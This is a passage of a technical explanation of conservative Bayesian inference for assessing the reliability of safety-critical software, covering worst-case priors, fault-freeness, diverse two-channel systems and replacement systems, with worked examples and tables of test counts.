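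The assessor with the Beta(2, 2000) prior needs slightly more tests than someone with a uniform prior, despite starting with 59 percent confidence in the claim instead of 0.1 percent. This prior is what a uniform prior would become after 1,999 successes and one failure, and the imaginary failure adds slightly more to the number of tests required than the imaginary successes save. The Beta(0.1, 100) prior, by contrast, puts half its probability on a pfd below about 6 in a million. Most of the remaining doubt concerns much worse systems, which a fairly short run of successes makes unlikely.

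An expert might be able to defend an expected pfd of 1 in 1,000, but all three curves have that expected value. Choosing a Beta curve makes assumptions about the rest of the expert's beliefs for mathematical convenience, and the choice can reduce the required testing by thousands of demands.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the number of tests required can depend on the shape of the prior. With a uniform prior, their target of surviving the next 46 demands requires 4,602 failure-free tests. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of pfd, and assumed the worst prior consistent with them. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 tests, depending on where they drew the ranges. An assessor who can defend a few such probabilities,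 but not the full shape of the prior, cannot rely on the smaller count and needs a method that uses only those probabilities.

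## Conservative Bayesian inference step by step

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is such a method. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states the beliefs about the pfd that they can defend, for example 90 percent confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000.
2. They consider every prior that agrees with those beliefs.
3. They update each of these priors on the test record with Bayes' theorem.
4. They report the worst result, for example the lowest posterior confidence in the claim.

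Two priors that agree with the 90 percent belief can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the first puts 90 percent of its probability on a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and 10 percent on 10⁻². The second puts 90 percent on exactly 10⁻⁴ and 10 percent just above 10⁻³. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the first gives 99.9995 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³, and the second gives 95.7 percent. An assessor who has stated only the 90 percent belief has no grounds for preferring the first prior. The CBI result is therefore 95.7 percent, the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the belief can give.

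Salako and Zhao write the reported figure for a claim that the pfd is at most p as

inf P(pfd ≤ p | n failure-free demands)

where "inf" is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, over all the priors that agree with the stated beliefs.

### Why the worst prior has only a few points

There are infinitely many such priors, so it is impossible to carry out steps 2 and 3 for each one. Theorems about the form of the worst prior make the search manageable.

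Stated beliefs divide the possible values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into intervals and give each interval a probability. Salako and Muhammad prove that, for predictions about future demands, a single point in each interval can replace the prior distribution there without changing the result. Any prior distribution that fits the beliefs gives a result between the lowest and highest that single points can produce. Because the result changes continuously as the points move, some choice of points gives exactly the same result as that distribution.

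Finding the worst curve then means finding the worst position of each point. One stated belief gives two intervals, so there are only two positions to find.

### The worst expected pfd after testing

Suppose the assessor is 1 − x confident that the pfd is at most y, and wants to know the probability of failure on the next demand. Before any tests, the worst prior puts probability x on a pfd of 1, which gives the bound x + y − xy. One successful demand rules out a system that always fails, so that prior is no longer the worst.

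Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior still has two points. It keeps probability 1 − x at y and moves probability x to a point z, somewhere between y and 1. After n failure-free demands the expected pfd is

M = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

and the worst z is the one that makes M largest. If z is close to 1, the system would almost certainly have failed a test, so the record nearly eliminates that possibility. If z is close to y, the system is hardly worse than claimed. The most damaging value lies in between, and setting the derivative to zero gives

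z = (1 + nM) / (n + 1)

When nM is small and there are more than a few tests, z is close to 1/n. In much longer records, z is noticeably higher, at about 1/n + M. A system with a pfd of 1/n has about a 37 percent chance of passing n tests, so it is bad enough to matter but could easily have escaped detection.

The bounds below are for a claimed pfd of 0.0005. They come from *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*, a manuscript version of the same paper.

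| Failure-free demands | Worst z, with 99% prior confidence | Worst expected pfd, with 99% prior confidence | Worst expected pfd, with 90% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010495 | 0.100450 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.003011 | 0.026821 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.000852 | 0.004235 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.000573 | 0.001278 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.000537 | 0.000891 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.000504 | 0.000539 |

We can check the entry for 50 demands. A system with a pfd of 0.0005 has a 97.5 percent chance of passing them all, and one with a pfd of 0.0202 has a 36.1 percent chance. Multiplying these chances by their weights, 0.99 and 0.01, gives 0.9656 and 0.0036. The expected pfd is therefore (0.0005 × 0.9656 + 0.0202 × 0.0036) / 0.9692, or about 0.000573.

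When the doubt is small, the bound exceeds y by roughly 0.37x/n, so even a short test removes most of what the doubt adds to the bound. With 99 percent prior confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005, seven failure-free demands are enough to bring the worst expected pfd below 1 in 1,000. Seven are enough only because the assessor was already very confident in a claim twice as strong. The tests make it unlikely that the system is extremely unreliable, but they provide almost no evidence about whether its pfd is 0.0005 or 0.002.

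### How possible fault-freeness removes the limit

The bound in the table never falls below 0.0005, however long the test runs. The assessor has said that the pfd is probably at most 0.0005 but not how far below, so the worst prior places all of that probability at a pfd of exactly 0.0005. A million successes would not change this, although most engineers would then believe the pfd was much lower.

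Bishop and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit. The assessor could state a second belief about some smaller pfd, which would then become the new limit. But this might require a reliable estimate of a very small probability, and experts are poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. Alternatively, the assessor could assign some probability, α, to the system having no relevant faults, in which case its pfd is exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier, because a simple design and formal verification are recognisable reasons to believe that the developers got everything right.

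With this belief the worst prior has a third point, at zero. A fault-free system passes every test, so the formula for the expected pfd becomes

M = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − α) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − α) + (1 − z)ⁿx + α]

The next table keeps total confidence in 0.0005 at 99 percent and changes only how much of it the assessor gives to fault-freeness.

| Prior probability of fault-freeness | Worst expected pfd before testing | After 50 failure-free demands | After 1,000 |
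|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.000573 | 0.000504 |
| 10% | 0.010445 | 0.000522 | 0.000426 |
| 50% | 0.010245 | 0.000318 | 0.000190 |
| 90% | 0.010045 | 0.000118 | 0.000032 |

The belief in fault-freeness makes almost no difference to the expected pfd before testing, because nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt. The belief matters much more once the tests have reduced the effect of that doubt.

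This formula keeps the middle point at y, so it needs a correction for longer records. In the last row, y stops being the worst position after about 2,000 demands, because a system with a pfd of 0.0005 would probably have failed by then. A somewhat better system is more likely to have survived, so it would raise the expected pfd more. After 10,000 demands, the formula gives about 0.4 in a million, but the true worst case is about 3.6 in a million. The corrected bound still approaches zero as the record grows, but only in proportion to 1/n.

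### The worst confidence in the claim

The running example requires 99 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, so the assessor needs a bound on confidence as well as on the expected pfd. Suppose the assessor believes with probability t that the pfd is at most e, and the claim is that it is at most p, where p is greater than e.

Posterior confidence in the claim is the share of the surviving probability that lies at or below p. To make this share as small as possible, we need the systems that satisfy the claim to be as unlikely as possible to pass the tests, and the others to be as likely as possible to pass. Among systems with a pfd of at most e, those at exactly e are the least likely to pass, so the worst prior puts probability t there. The remaining 1 − t could lie anywhere above e. Any of it between e and p would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts it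 all just above p, where a system violates the claim but has the best chance of passing. The worst-case confidence after n failure-free demands is therefore

t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general version that also covers records with failures.

To find how many tests are needed, it is easier to work with odds. The prior odds are t / (1 − t), and each success multiplies them by (1 − e) / (1 − p). For a required confidence c, the assessor needs

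n ≥ ln[c(1 − t) / ((1 − c)t)] / ln[(1 − e) / (1 − p)]

With 90 percent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the prior odds are 9 to 1. Reaching 99 percent confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, means multiplying the odds by 11. This takes ln 11 / ln(0.9999 / 0.999) = 2.3979 / 0.00090050 ≈ 2,662.9, or 2,663 failure-free demands. If the 90 percent belief is that the pfd is exactly zero, the divisor becomes 0.0010005 and 2,397 demands are enough.

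The classical count is 4,603, so these beliefs save 42 and 48 percent of the tests. Weaker beliefs save less or even add to the total:

| Prior confidence | That the pfd is zero | That it is at most 10⁻⁴ | That it is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,789 | 7,543 | 13,575 |
| 50% | 4,593 | 5,103 | 9,184 |
| 90% | 2,397 | 2,663 | 4,793 |
| 95% | 1,650 | 1,834 | 3,299 |

An assessor needs about 61 percent prior confidence in 10⁻⁴ before CBI gives a smaller count than the classical method. Even then, the CBI count holds only for someone who accepts that prior, which the classical method does not need.

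The distance between e and p matters as much as the prior confidence. Tests can easily distinguish a pfd of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻³, but 5 × 10⁻⁴ is harder to distinguish from 10⁻³. With 90 percent prior confidence in a pfd of 9 × 10⁻⁴, the assessor would need about 24,000 tests. Zhao and colleagues point out that no number of tests is enough to support a claim stronger than e. All of the probability t could lie at exactly e, where the claim is false.

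A failure in the record changes the worst-case prior, which now puts the 90 percent at a failure probability as close to zero as the stated beliefs allow, because a fault-free system cannot fail and a nearly fault-free one hardly ever does. If the beliefs allow zero itself, one failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and further successes cannot restore it. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by also stating a lower limit on the failure probability, on the grounds that some hardware failures are always possible.

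In the running example, suppose that the assessor is 90 percent confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ and certain that it is at least 10⁻⁶. If one failure has been observed, reaching 99 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ takes 9,312 demands in total, compared with 6,635 for a uniform prior. Reducing the lower limit to 10⁻⁹ raises the total to 16,207, so the choice of lower limit can add thousands of demands.

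### Predicting a run of future demands

An operator may care most about whether the system will complete its working life without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, predict this using only a prior probability of fault-freeness. They assume the pfd of a faulty system has whatever value gives the worst forecast.

Suppose a fleet of cars has used a system for a year without failure, and the assessor initially gave the system a 50 percent chance of being fault-free. The worst-case probability of another failure-free year, with the same amount of use, is about 83 percent. If the initial chance was 90 percent, it is about 97 percent. For much longer periods, this probability falls towards the initial 50 or 90 percent, because a faulty system would eventually fail.

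In a November 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad give a general solution to this kind of problem. The assessor may state probabilities for any number of pfd intervals, the record may contain r failures, and the prediction may cover any number m of future demands. Earlier researchers had solved special cases one at a time, with methods that could look unrelated.

Without failures, the solution depends on one value of the pfd, which Salako and Muhammad call an attractor. In every interval below the attractor, the worst prior puts the probability at the upper end. In every interval above it, the probability goes to the lower end, and in the interval that contains it, to the attractor itself. If a is the attractor, qᵢ the probability of interval i and xᵢ the position of its point, then the worst-case probability R of surviving m more demands after n successes satisfies two equations:

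R = (1 − a)ᵐ (n + m) / n

R = Σ qᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ⁺ᵐ / Σ qᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ

The two equations depend on each other, so the assessor can guess R, find a from the first equation, place the points, and calculate a new R from the second. They repeat this until R stops changing. The procedure converged quickly in the cases that Salako and Muhammad checked, but they have not proved that it does so for CBI problems in general. With two intervals and m equal to 1, the solution reduces to the formula of Bishop and colleagues.

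For example, suppose the assessor assigns 90 percent probability to a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴, 9 percent to a pfd between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and 1 percent to anything higher. After 1,000 failure-free demands, they want to know the chance that the system survives another 100. A first guess of 98 percent for this chance puts the attractor at about 0.00115, in the top interval. The worst prior then has 90 percent at 10⁻⁴, 9 percent at 10⁻³ and 1 percent at 0.00115, and the second equation gives a 98.6 percent chance of survival. Repeating the calculation with this value moves the attractor to 0.00109 but leaves the answer at 98.6 percent.

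When the record contains failures, there is also a "repeller", a second value that nearby probability moves away from. The probability in the lowest interval moves to a pfd of zero, and it drops out of the calculation because software with that pfd could not have failed. If only one other interval remains, all its probability can move to a pfd of 1, which makes the worst-case chance of survival zero however many successes there are. The assessor therefore needs at least three intervals, and evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

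Even three intervals may not be enough. If the target is a 99.01 percent chance of surviving 46 demands and the second boundary is higher than about 2.2 in 10,000, the target can never be met after a single failure.

Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who keeps only a few probabilities from a uniform prior needs many test demands, and a failure also raises this number. With boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the same target takes 40,440 demands if none fails and 62,567 if one does. These numbers are high partly because a uniform prior gives only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. An assessor with good evidence for the system would state stronger beliefs and need far fewer demands.

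### A worst case for one question only

The worst prior depends on the quantity being assessed. For the expected pfd, it puts probability on systems bad enough to raise the average. For confidence in a pfd bound of 10⁻³, it favours systems that only just violate the bound, since they are the hardest to detect.

Failure-free tests can greatly reduce the worst-case expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) while barely raising the worst-case confidence in a pfd bound. If an assessor is 99 percent confident before testing that the pfd is at most 0.0005, 50 failure-free demands reduce the worst-case expected pfd from 0.010495 to 0.000573. The same tests raise the worst-case confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 only from 99 percent to 99.02 percent.

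Zhao and colleagues warn against finding the worst prior for one quantity and then using that prior to calculate another. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that the system's probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻⁴, and the system has passed 100 tests.

| Prior used | Confidence in 10⁻³ | Expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for confidence | 90.8% | 0.00018 |
| Worst for expected pfd | 96.2% | 0.00049 |

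Only the 90.8 percent and 0.00049 figures are safe to report. The other two are too optimistic because each comes from a prior that is the worst case for a different quantity.

The prior that gives the worst expected pfd does not give the lowest confidence in fault-freeness. Bishop and colleagues use that prior to show that confidence in fault-freeness can approach certainty after enough successes, however small it was at the start. With a 10 percent prior probability of fault-freeness and 99 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005, it gives more than 15 percent after 1,000 demands. But the same beliefs also allow faulty systems with a pfd so close to zero that no feasible test could reveal it. If the 89 percent probability of a faulty system within the bound is placed there, confidence in fault-freeness is still only 10.04 percent after 1,000 demands and can never exceed 10.1 percent.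 Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking a probability of fault-freeness from a prior chosen for another prediction.

A related shortcut uses the bound M on the expected pfd to estimate the chance of surviving m demands as (1 − M)ᵐ. Bishop and colleagues call this incorrect, because the worst prior for survival differs from the worst prior for the expected pfd. The estimate is still pessimistic, because the average chance of survival over several possible pfds is never lower than the chance of survival at their average (Jensen's inequality).

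However, the shortcut's answer can be far too low to be useful. With a 90 percent prior probability that the system is fault-free and 50 successful tests, the bound in the earlier table is 0.000118, and the shortcut gives a 31 percent chance of surviving 10,000 demands. The true worst case is at least 90 percent, because a fault-free system survives any number of demands and the successful tests have only raised the probability that it is fault-free.

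### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

Statisticians studied sets of priors before engineers developed CBI. In robust Bayesian analysis, they calculate the lowest and highest posterior results over a set of priors. The gap between them shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. With 90 percent prior confidence in 10⁻⁴ and 100 successes, posterior confidence in 10⁻³ ranges from 90.8 to 100 percent. After 2,663 successes, the range is 99 to 100 percent.

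CBI uses the same mathematics but reports only the unfavourable end. Salako and Muhammad explain that the aim is to check whether the worst result is still acceptable, so a wide gap does not matter if its lower end is high enough. They relate this to Γ-maximin, a decision rule that chooses the action whose worst expected outcome is best. Here the actions are accepting and rejecting the system, and the assessor accepts it if the worst-case chance of survival meets the required minimum.

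In imprecise probability, the assessor can also give a range for each belief, such as 85 to 95 percent confidence in 10⁻⁴. The beliefs in CBI are usually partial but precise, as *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* puts it. The assessor gives exact probabilities for a few statements about the prior curve and leaves most of it unspecified. Salako and Muhammad suggest allowing ranges in future work. Ranges are already easy to handle in the failure-free confidence formula, because lower prior confidence always gives a lower result. The assessor can use the low end of the range, 85 percent, which raises the number of tests from 2,663 to 3,177.

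Robust analysis can also produce results that are too wide to use. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) consider someone estimating the average of a variable that lies between 0 and 1 and has an unknown distribution. The person specifies beliefs about any finite number of the distribution's moments, which are the averages of the variable's powers, and then observes data very precisely. The possible posterior estimates can still cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, however much data there is, because the set of priors includes some that make the observed data extremely improbable unless the average is near one end.

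CBI avoids this problem by fixing the probability of the test record for each pfd. A system with pfd p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ under every prior, so only p is uncertain. This makes the bounds useful, but they hold only if the model of the tests is right.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

One objection to CBI is that no engineer believes the worst prior, under which a protection system's pfd is either exactly 10⁻⁴ or just over 10⁻³. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated probabilities, and the worst prior is only a cautious interpretation of them. This two-point prior is used to calculate a limit that holds for every prior the assessor might have, including a smooth and sensible one.

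The worst prior also changes as the tests proceed. In CBI the stated beliefs stay the same, but the assessor recalculates the worst case for each new record. It may seem wrong for a prior to depend on the data. Owhadi and colleagues, discussing robust analysis in general, reply that worst priors always do, so rejecting them for that reason would mean rejecting any analysis of how sensitive a result is to the prior.

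The objection has more force when the assessor has justified beliefs that they have not stated, but then they should state them. If they can also defend the view that half of the remaining 10 percent lies between 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, the number of tests needed for 99 percent confidence in 10⁻³ falls from 2,663 to 1,865. Salako and Muhammad show that as the assessor adds more and narrower intervals, the CBI forecast approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. CBI's pessimism therefore depends on how much of the prior the assessor cannot or will not specify.

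Sometimes the result is still too pessimistic to support a useful claim. Strigini and Povyakalo call deliberate pessimism a "two-edged sword", because it prevents dangerous mistakes but can make a prediction useless. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* suggests that very conservative results can still serve as warnings to engineers and regulators about claims that rest on less rigorous reasoning.

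Strigini and Povyakalo warn about one such claim. An assessor may give a system a 90 percent chance of being fault-free and use a uniform prior for the pfd if it has faults. With this seemingly very cautious prior, a few successes remove most of the doubt, because a faulty system would be expected to fail on half of its demands and so would fail almost immediately.

| | Expected pfd before testing | After 100 failure-free demands |
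|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior if faulty | 0.05 | 0.000011 |
| Worst prior for 100 demands | 0.001 | 0.00039 |

The uniform prior starts about 50 times more pessimistic and ends about 36 times more optimistic. An assessor with good reasons to believe in the uniform prior may use it. Otherwise, the comparison shows how much of the favourable result comes from an unjustified assumption.

CBI can also be too optimistic, because its guarantee covers only the parts of the prior that the assessor left unspecified and does not protect against a wrong model of the tests. The formulas in this section assume independent tests, a realistic operational profile and an error-free test oracle. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

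CBI also does not correct a stated belief that is too strong. Suppose an assessor claims 90 percent confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ when the evidence justifies only 60 percent. After 2,663 failure-free demands, they will report 99 percent confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, but only 94.3 percent is justified. The remaining doubt is almost six times what they reported, even though they used the worst-case prior and did the calculation correctly.

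## Where the prior belief can come from

CBI needs at least one belief about the system that the assessor can defend without using the test record. In the running example, 90 percent confidence in a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴ reduced the number of failure-free tests needed from 4,603 to 2,663. Evidence for such a belief can come from how engineers designed and checked the system, from similar systems, from the system it replaces, or from its own earlier operation.

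### Belief that the system has no faults

Standards such as IEC 61508 specify which methods developers should use for a given level of risk, and operators often cite compliance as evidence of a low probability of failure on demand (pfd). Strigini and Povyakalo see no scientific basis for this inference. The methods may well reduce the number of faults, but that number does not determine the pfd, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. They propose using the same evidence to support the belief that the system has no relevant faults. The methods are meant to achieve this, and in a simple enough product they may do so.

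The assessor states this belief as a probability of fault-freeness, which is also a lower limit on the system's chance of surviving any number of demands. An assessor who relied on a probability of failure on demand would have to show a value of about 10⁻⁵ to be 90 percent sure of 10,000 demands without a failure, and about 10⁻⁶ for 100,000 demands. A 90 percent probability of fault-freeness is enough for both. It also stays valid at a plant with a different operational profile, as long as the range of demands and the correct responses are the same.

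Few regulators would accept this belief alone, because it leaves a 10 percent chance that the system has faults, and a faulty system might fail very often. Passing tests reduces that risk. If a protection system with a 90 percent prior probability of being fault-free passes 1,000 tests, the worst-case chance that it handles 100 real demands without failing is about 99.6 percent.

Aviation certification may already work this way. The standard DO-178C sets 26 objectives for software at Level D, 62 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A, the most critical. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the extra objectives make certifiers more confident that the software is fault-free, rather than showing a lower failure rate. They proposed to test this theory by asking certifiers to estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 systems that met all seven objectives in one part of the standard would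 ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They also planned to count systems in service that had never failed for that reason, and to ask certifiers whether the theory was plausible. Certifiers' agreement would show that the theory describes how they think, but their probabilities could still be wrong.

Strigini and Povyakalo outline two ways to estimate the prior probability that a program is fault-free. One is to point to earlier products of the same process that turned out to be fault-free. The other is to combine the number of faults expected before verification with the share that verification catches. For example, if programs of a certain kind contain two relevant faults on average and verification catches 95 percent of them, an average of 0.1 faults per program remains. If the faults occur independently, about 90 percent of the programs then have none.

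Both arguments share a weakness, because nobody can be certain an old product had no faults, or know how many faults verification missed. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore allow the assessor to replace zero with a very small pfd. In the running example, this raises the number of tests needed only slightly, from 2,397 with 90 percent confidence in a pfd of zero to 2,421 with 90 percent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵.

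Strigini and Povyakalo consider it an advantage that a single failure invalidates a claim of fault-freeness. When a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, its operator normally withdraws and repairs it, or has to show that the failure had another cause or that the fault is tolerable. In all of these cases, the old argument is no longer valid.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

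A belief in fault-freeness is especially useful when a plant has two protection systems and either can shut it down, as at Sizewell B. If each system has a pfd of 10⁻³, the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁶ only if their failures are independent, and they may not be, because some demands may be difficult for both. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is difficult, that each system has a separate 10 percent chance of mishandling a difficult demand, and that neither fails on any other demand. Each system's pfd is then 10⁻³, but both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent failures.

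Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by making different claims about the two channels. Channel A is complex and has a pfd of p_A. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, and p_B is the probability that it is not. They show that

system pfd ≤ p_A × p_B

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, very cautiously, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is perfect does not vary between demands, so if p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on a given demand. The system pfd is therefore at most p_A times p_B, the probability that B is imperfect. If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², this bound is 10⁻⁵.

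In practice the assessor knows neither number exactly, and doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that the channels share a fault, and assuming that the system always fails if they do. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

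where P_A and P_B are the assessor's expected values when there is no shared fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommended for claims about common causes. In the example, this doubles the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor can justify only 10⁻⁴ for C, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and almost all of it comes from possible shared faults. The argument therefore depends on how well engineers have ruled out shared sensors, shared mechanisms and shared misunderstandings.

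Another result, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not require the assessor to say how the doubts are connected. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) explain in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* that the assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the two doubts. Someone who is 99 percent confident that p_A is at most 10⁻³ and 95 percent confident that p_B is at most 0.1 can be at least 94 percent confident that the system pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. The remaining 6 percent doubt still matters, because without further evidence the expected pfd could be as high as 0.06.

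In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach from perfect channels to "quasi-perfect" ones, which are close enough to perfect for practical purposes.

### The record of earlier similar systems

Developers often ask regulators to trust a new system because they have built similar ones that worked. Zhao and colleagues turn this argument into a calculation by supposing that the development process has an unknown probability, θ, of producing a perfect system. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that θ is at least 0.9 can put the next system's chance of being perfect at no less than 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent. The calculation also shows how much the record of earlier systems should change the assessor's 95 percent confidence.

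In a simplified version, every imperfect system has the same known pfd, π. If k earlier systems have each handled n demands without failure, the probability of this record is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ]ᵏ

An assessor who states only a 95 percent belief that θ is at least 0.9 learns nothing from the record, because the worst prior puts θ either at 0.9 or just below it, and no record can distinguish the two. The following figures are for an assessor who also starts with a 90 percent belief that θ is at least 0.99.

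| Earlier systems | Failure-free demands on each | Pfd of an imperfect system | Remaining doubt that θ is at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.05% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.8% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.3% |

Observing more systems helps much more than observing more demands on each one. A system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would almost certainly fail within 10,000 demands, so another 990,000 add almost no evidence. But if imperfect systems have a pfd of only 10⁻⁶, 10,000 demands can hardly distinguish them from perfect ones, and even 50 good records barely reduce the doubt.

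Nobody knows the pfd of imperfect systems, so Zhao and colleagues also give a version that doesn't assume it is known. The assessor instead states beliefs about R, the probability that the process produces a system that is imperfect but still passes its n demands. If the assessor states only one belief about θ and one about R, a record of ten successful systems can increase their doubt. In one example, it rises from 5 percent to 5.7 percent.

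This happens because the worst prior includes a process that makes slightly too few perfect systems but whose imperfect systems all pass. A clean record is more likely from this process than from one that sometimes makes bad systems, so seeing one shifts belief towards this process. The assessor can avoid the problem by stating a second belief about θ and a firm upper limit on R. Ten successful systems then reduce the doubt to about 2 percent in some examples, but the doubt still rises if the limit on R is too high.

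The full version needs seven numbers. Zhao and colleagues imagine an operator and a regulator negotiating each one instead of arguing about the final claim. But R is an unfamiliar quantity, and few developers have built 50 similar systems using the same process. The assessor also has to show that the new system belongs with the old ones, and a more complicated design or a new team could undermine that argument.

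### A replacement for an older system

When an operator replaces a protection system with a new one for the same job, the old system's history may be relevant to the prior belief about the new one. Regulators already use this kind of argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires that changes leave safety "globally at least equivalent".

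Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express the belief as a probability, c, that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's. Suppose the assessor is 99 percent confident that the old pfd is at most 10⁻³, and 90 percent confident that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected pfd of the new system is 0.11, because the two doubts could add up to an 11 percent chance that it always fails. After 10 failure-free tests the bound is 0.005, and after 1,000 it is 0.00104.

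As with a single system, the bound cannot fall below the stated limit, here 0.001, unless the assessor also allows for the possibility that the system is perfect. If the old system has a 50 percent chance of being perfect, there is at least a 40 percent chance that both systems are, and the bound falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 tests and 0.000037 after 10,000.

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this prior is optimistic once the new system has passed some tests, even though it seems cautious to give no credit for improvement.

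Suppose, for example, that the old system is equally likely to have a pfd of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻². If its pfd is 10⁻⁵, the new system has the same pfd. If its pfd is 10⁻², the new system has a pfd of 10⁻³. The new system is therefore never worse than the old one.

| Prior for the new system | Expected pfd before testing | Expected pfd after 1,000 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the old system: 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻² | 0.0050 | 0.000010 |
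| With the improvement: 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³ | 0.0005 | 0.00028 |

A system with a pfd of 10⁻² would almost certainly fail within 1,000 demands. An assessor with the copied prior who sees 1,000 successes therefore concludes that the pfd must be 10⁻⁵. But a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 37 percent chance of passing, so the same successes leave considerable doubt about whether the pfd is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. The improvement makes a bad system harder to detect, but its pfd is still 100 times that of a good one. As a result, the copied prior gives an expected pfd about 27 times too low.

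Smoother curves make the error smaller but don't eliminate it. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system's pfd follows a Beta(0.9, 900) curve, with an expected value of about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free demands, copying this curve gives an expected pfd of 9 in a million, whereas the worst case is 26 in a million.

How strongly we can believe a system has improved depends on what changed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, compare several cases. If engineers add an independent monitor that can also shut the plant down, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. The improvement then holds whatever the old pfd was, unless the monitor causes a new problem. Better development methods give weaker support because they improve systems on average,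 and this system may be an exception. When a fault has been repaired, doubt about the improvement depends on how often similar repairs have made systems worse.

The same reasoning applies when a system moves to an environment that seems no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues give a well-known case where that belief was wrong, the reuse of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform on Ariane 5.

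Even a strong belief in improvement may save few tests. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that each system has a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴, and 95 percent confident that the new one is no worse. The formula of Salako and colleagues gives these numbers of failure-free tests for 99 percent confidence in 10⁻³, if the old system might be perfect:

| Failure-free demands on the old system | Tests needed on the new system |
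|---|---|
| 0 | 2,663 |
| 1 | 2,726 |
| 1,000 | 2,416 |
| 3,000 | 2,344 |
| 10,000 | 3,068 |
| 100,000 | 13,063 |

The old system's record reduces the number of tests the new system needs by about 12 percent at best, and a very long record greatly increases that number. The assessor has left a 5 percent chance that the new system is worse than the old one, and the worst-case prior assigns that chance to a case where the old system is perfect and the new one just misses its target. A long run of successes makes it more likely that the old system is perfect, which also makes this case more likely.

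Few engineers would accept that evidence that the old system performed well should reduce confidence in its replacement. But an assessor who rejects this has to state a belief that excludes it, and have evidence for that belief. Salako and colleagues examined the stronger belief that improvement is equally likely whether the old system is good or bad. This belief helps in some cases, but the required number of tests still rises when the old system's record is extremely long.

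### The system's own safe operation

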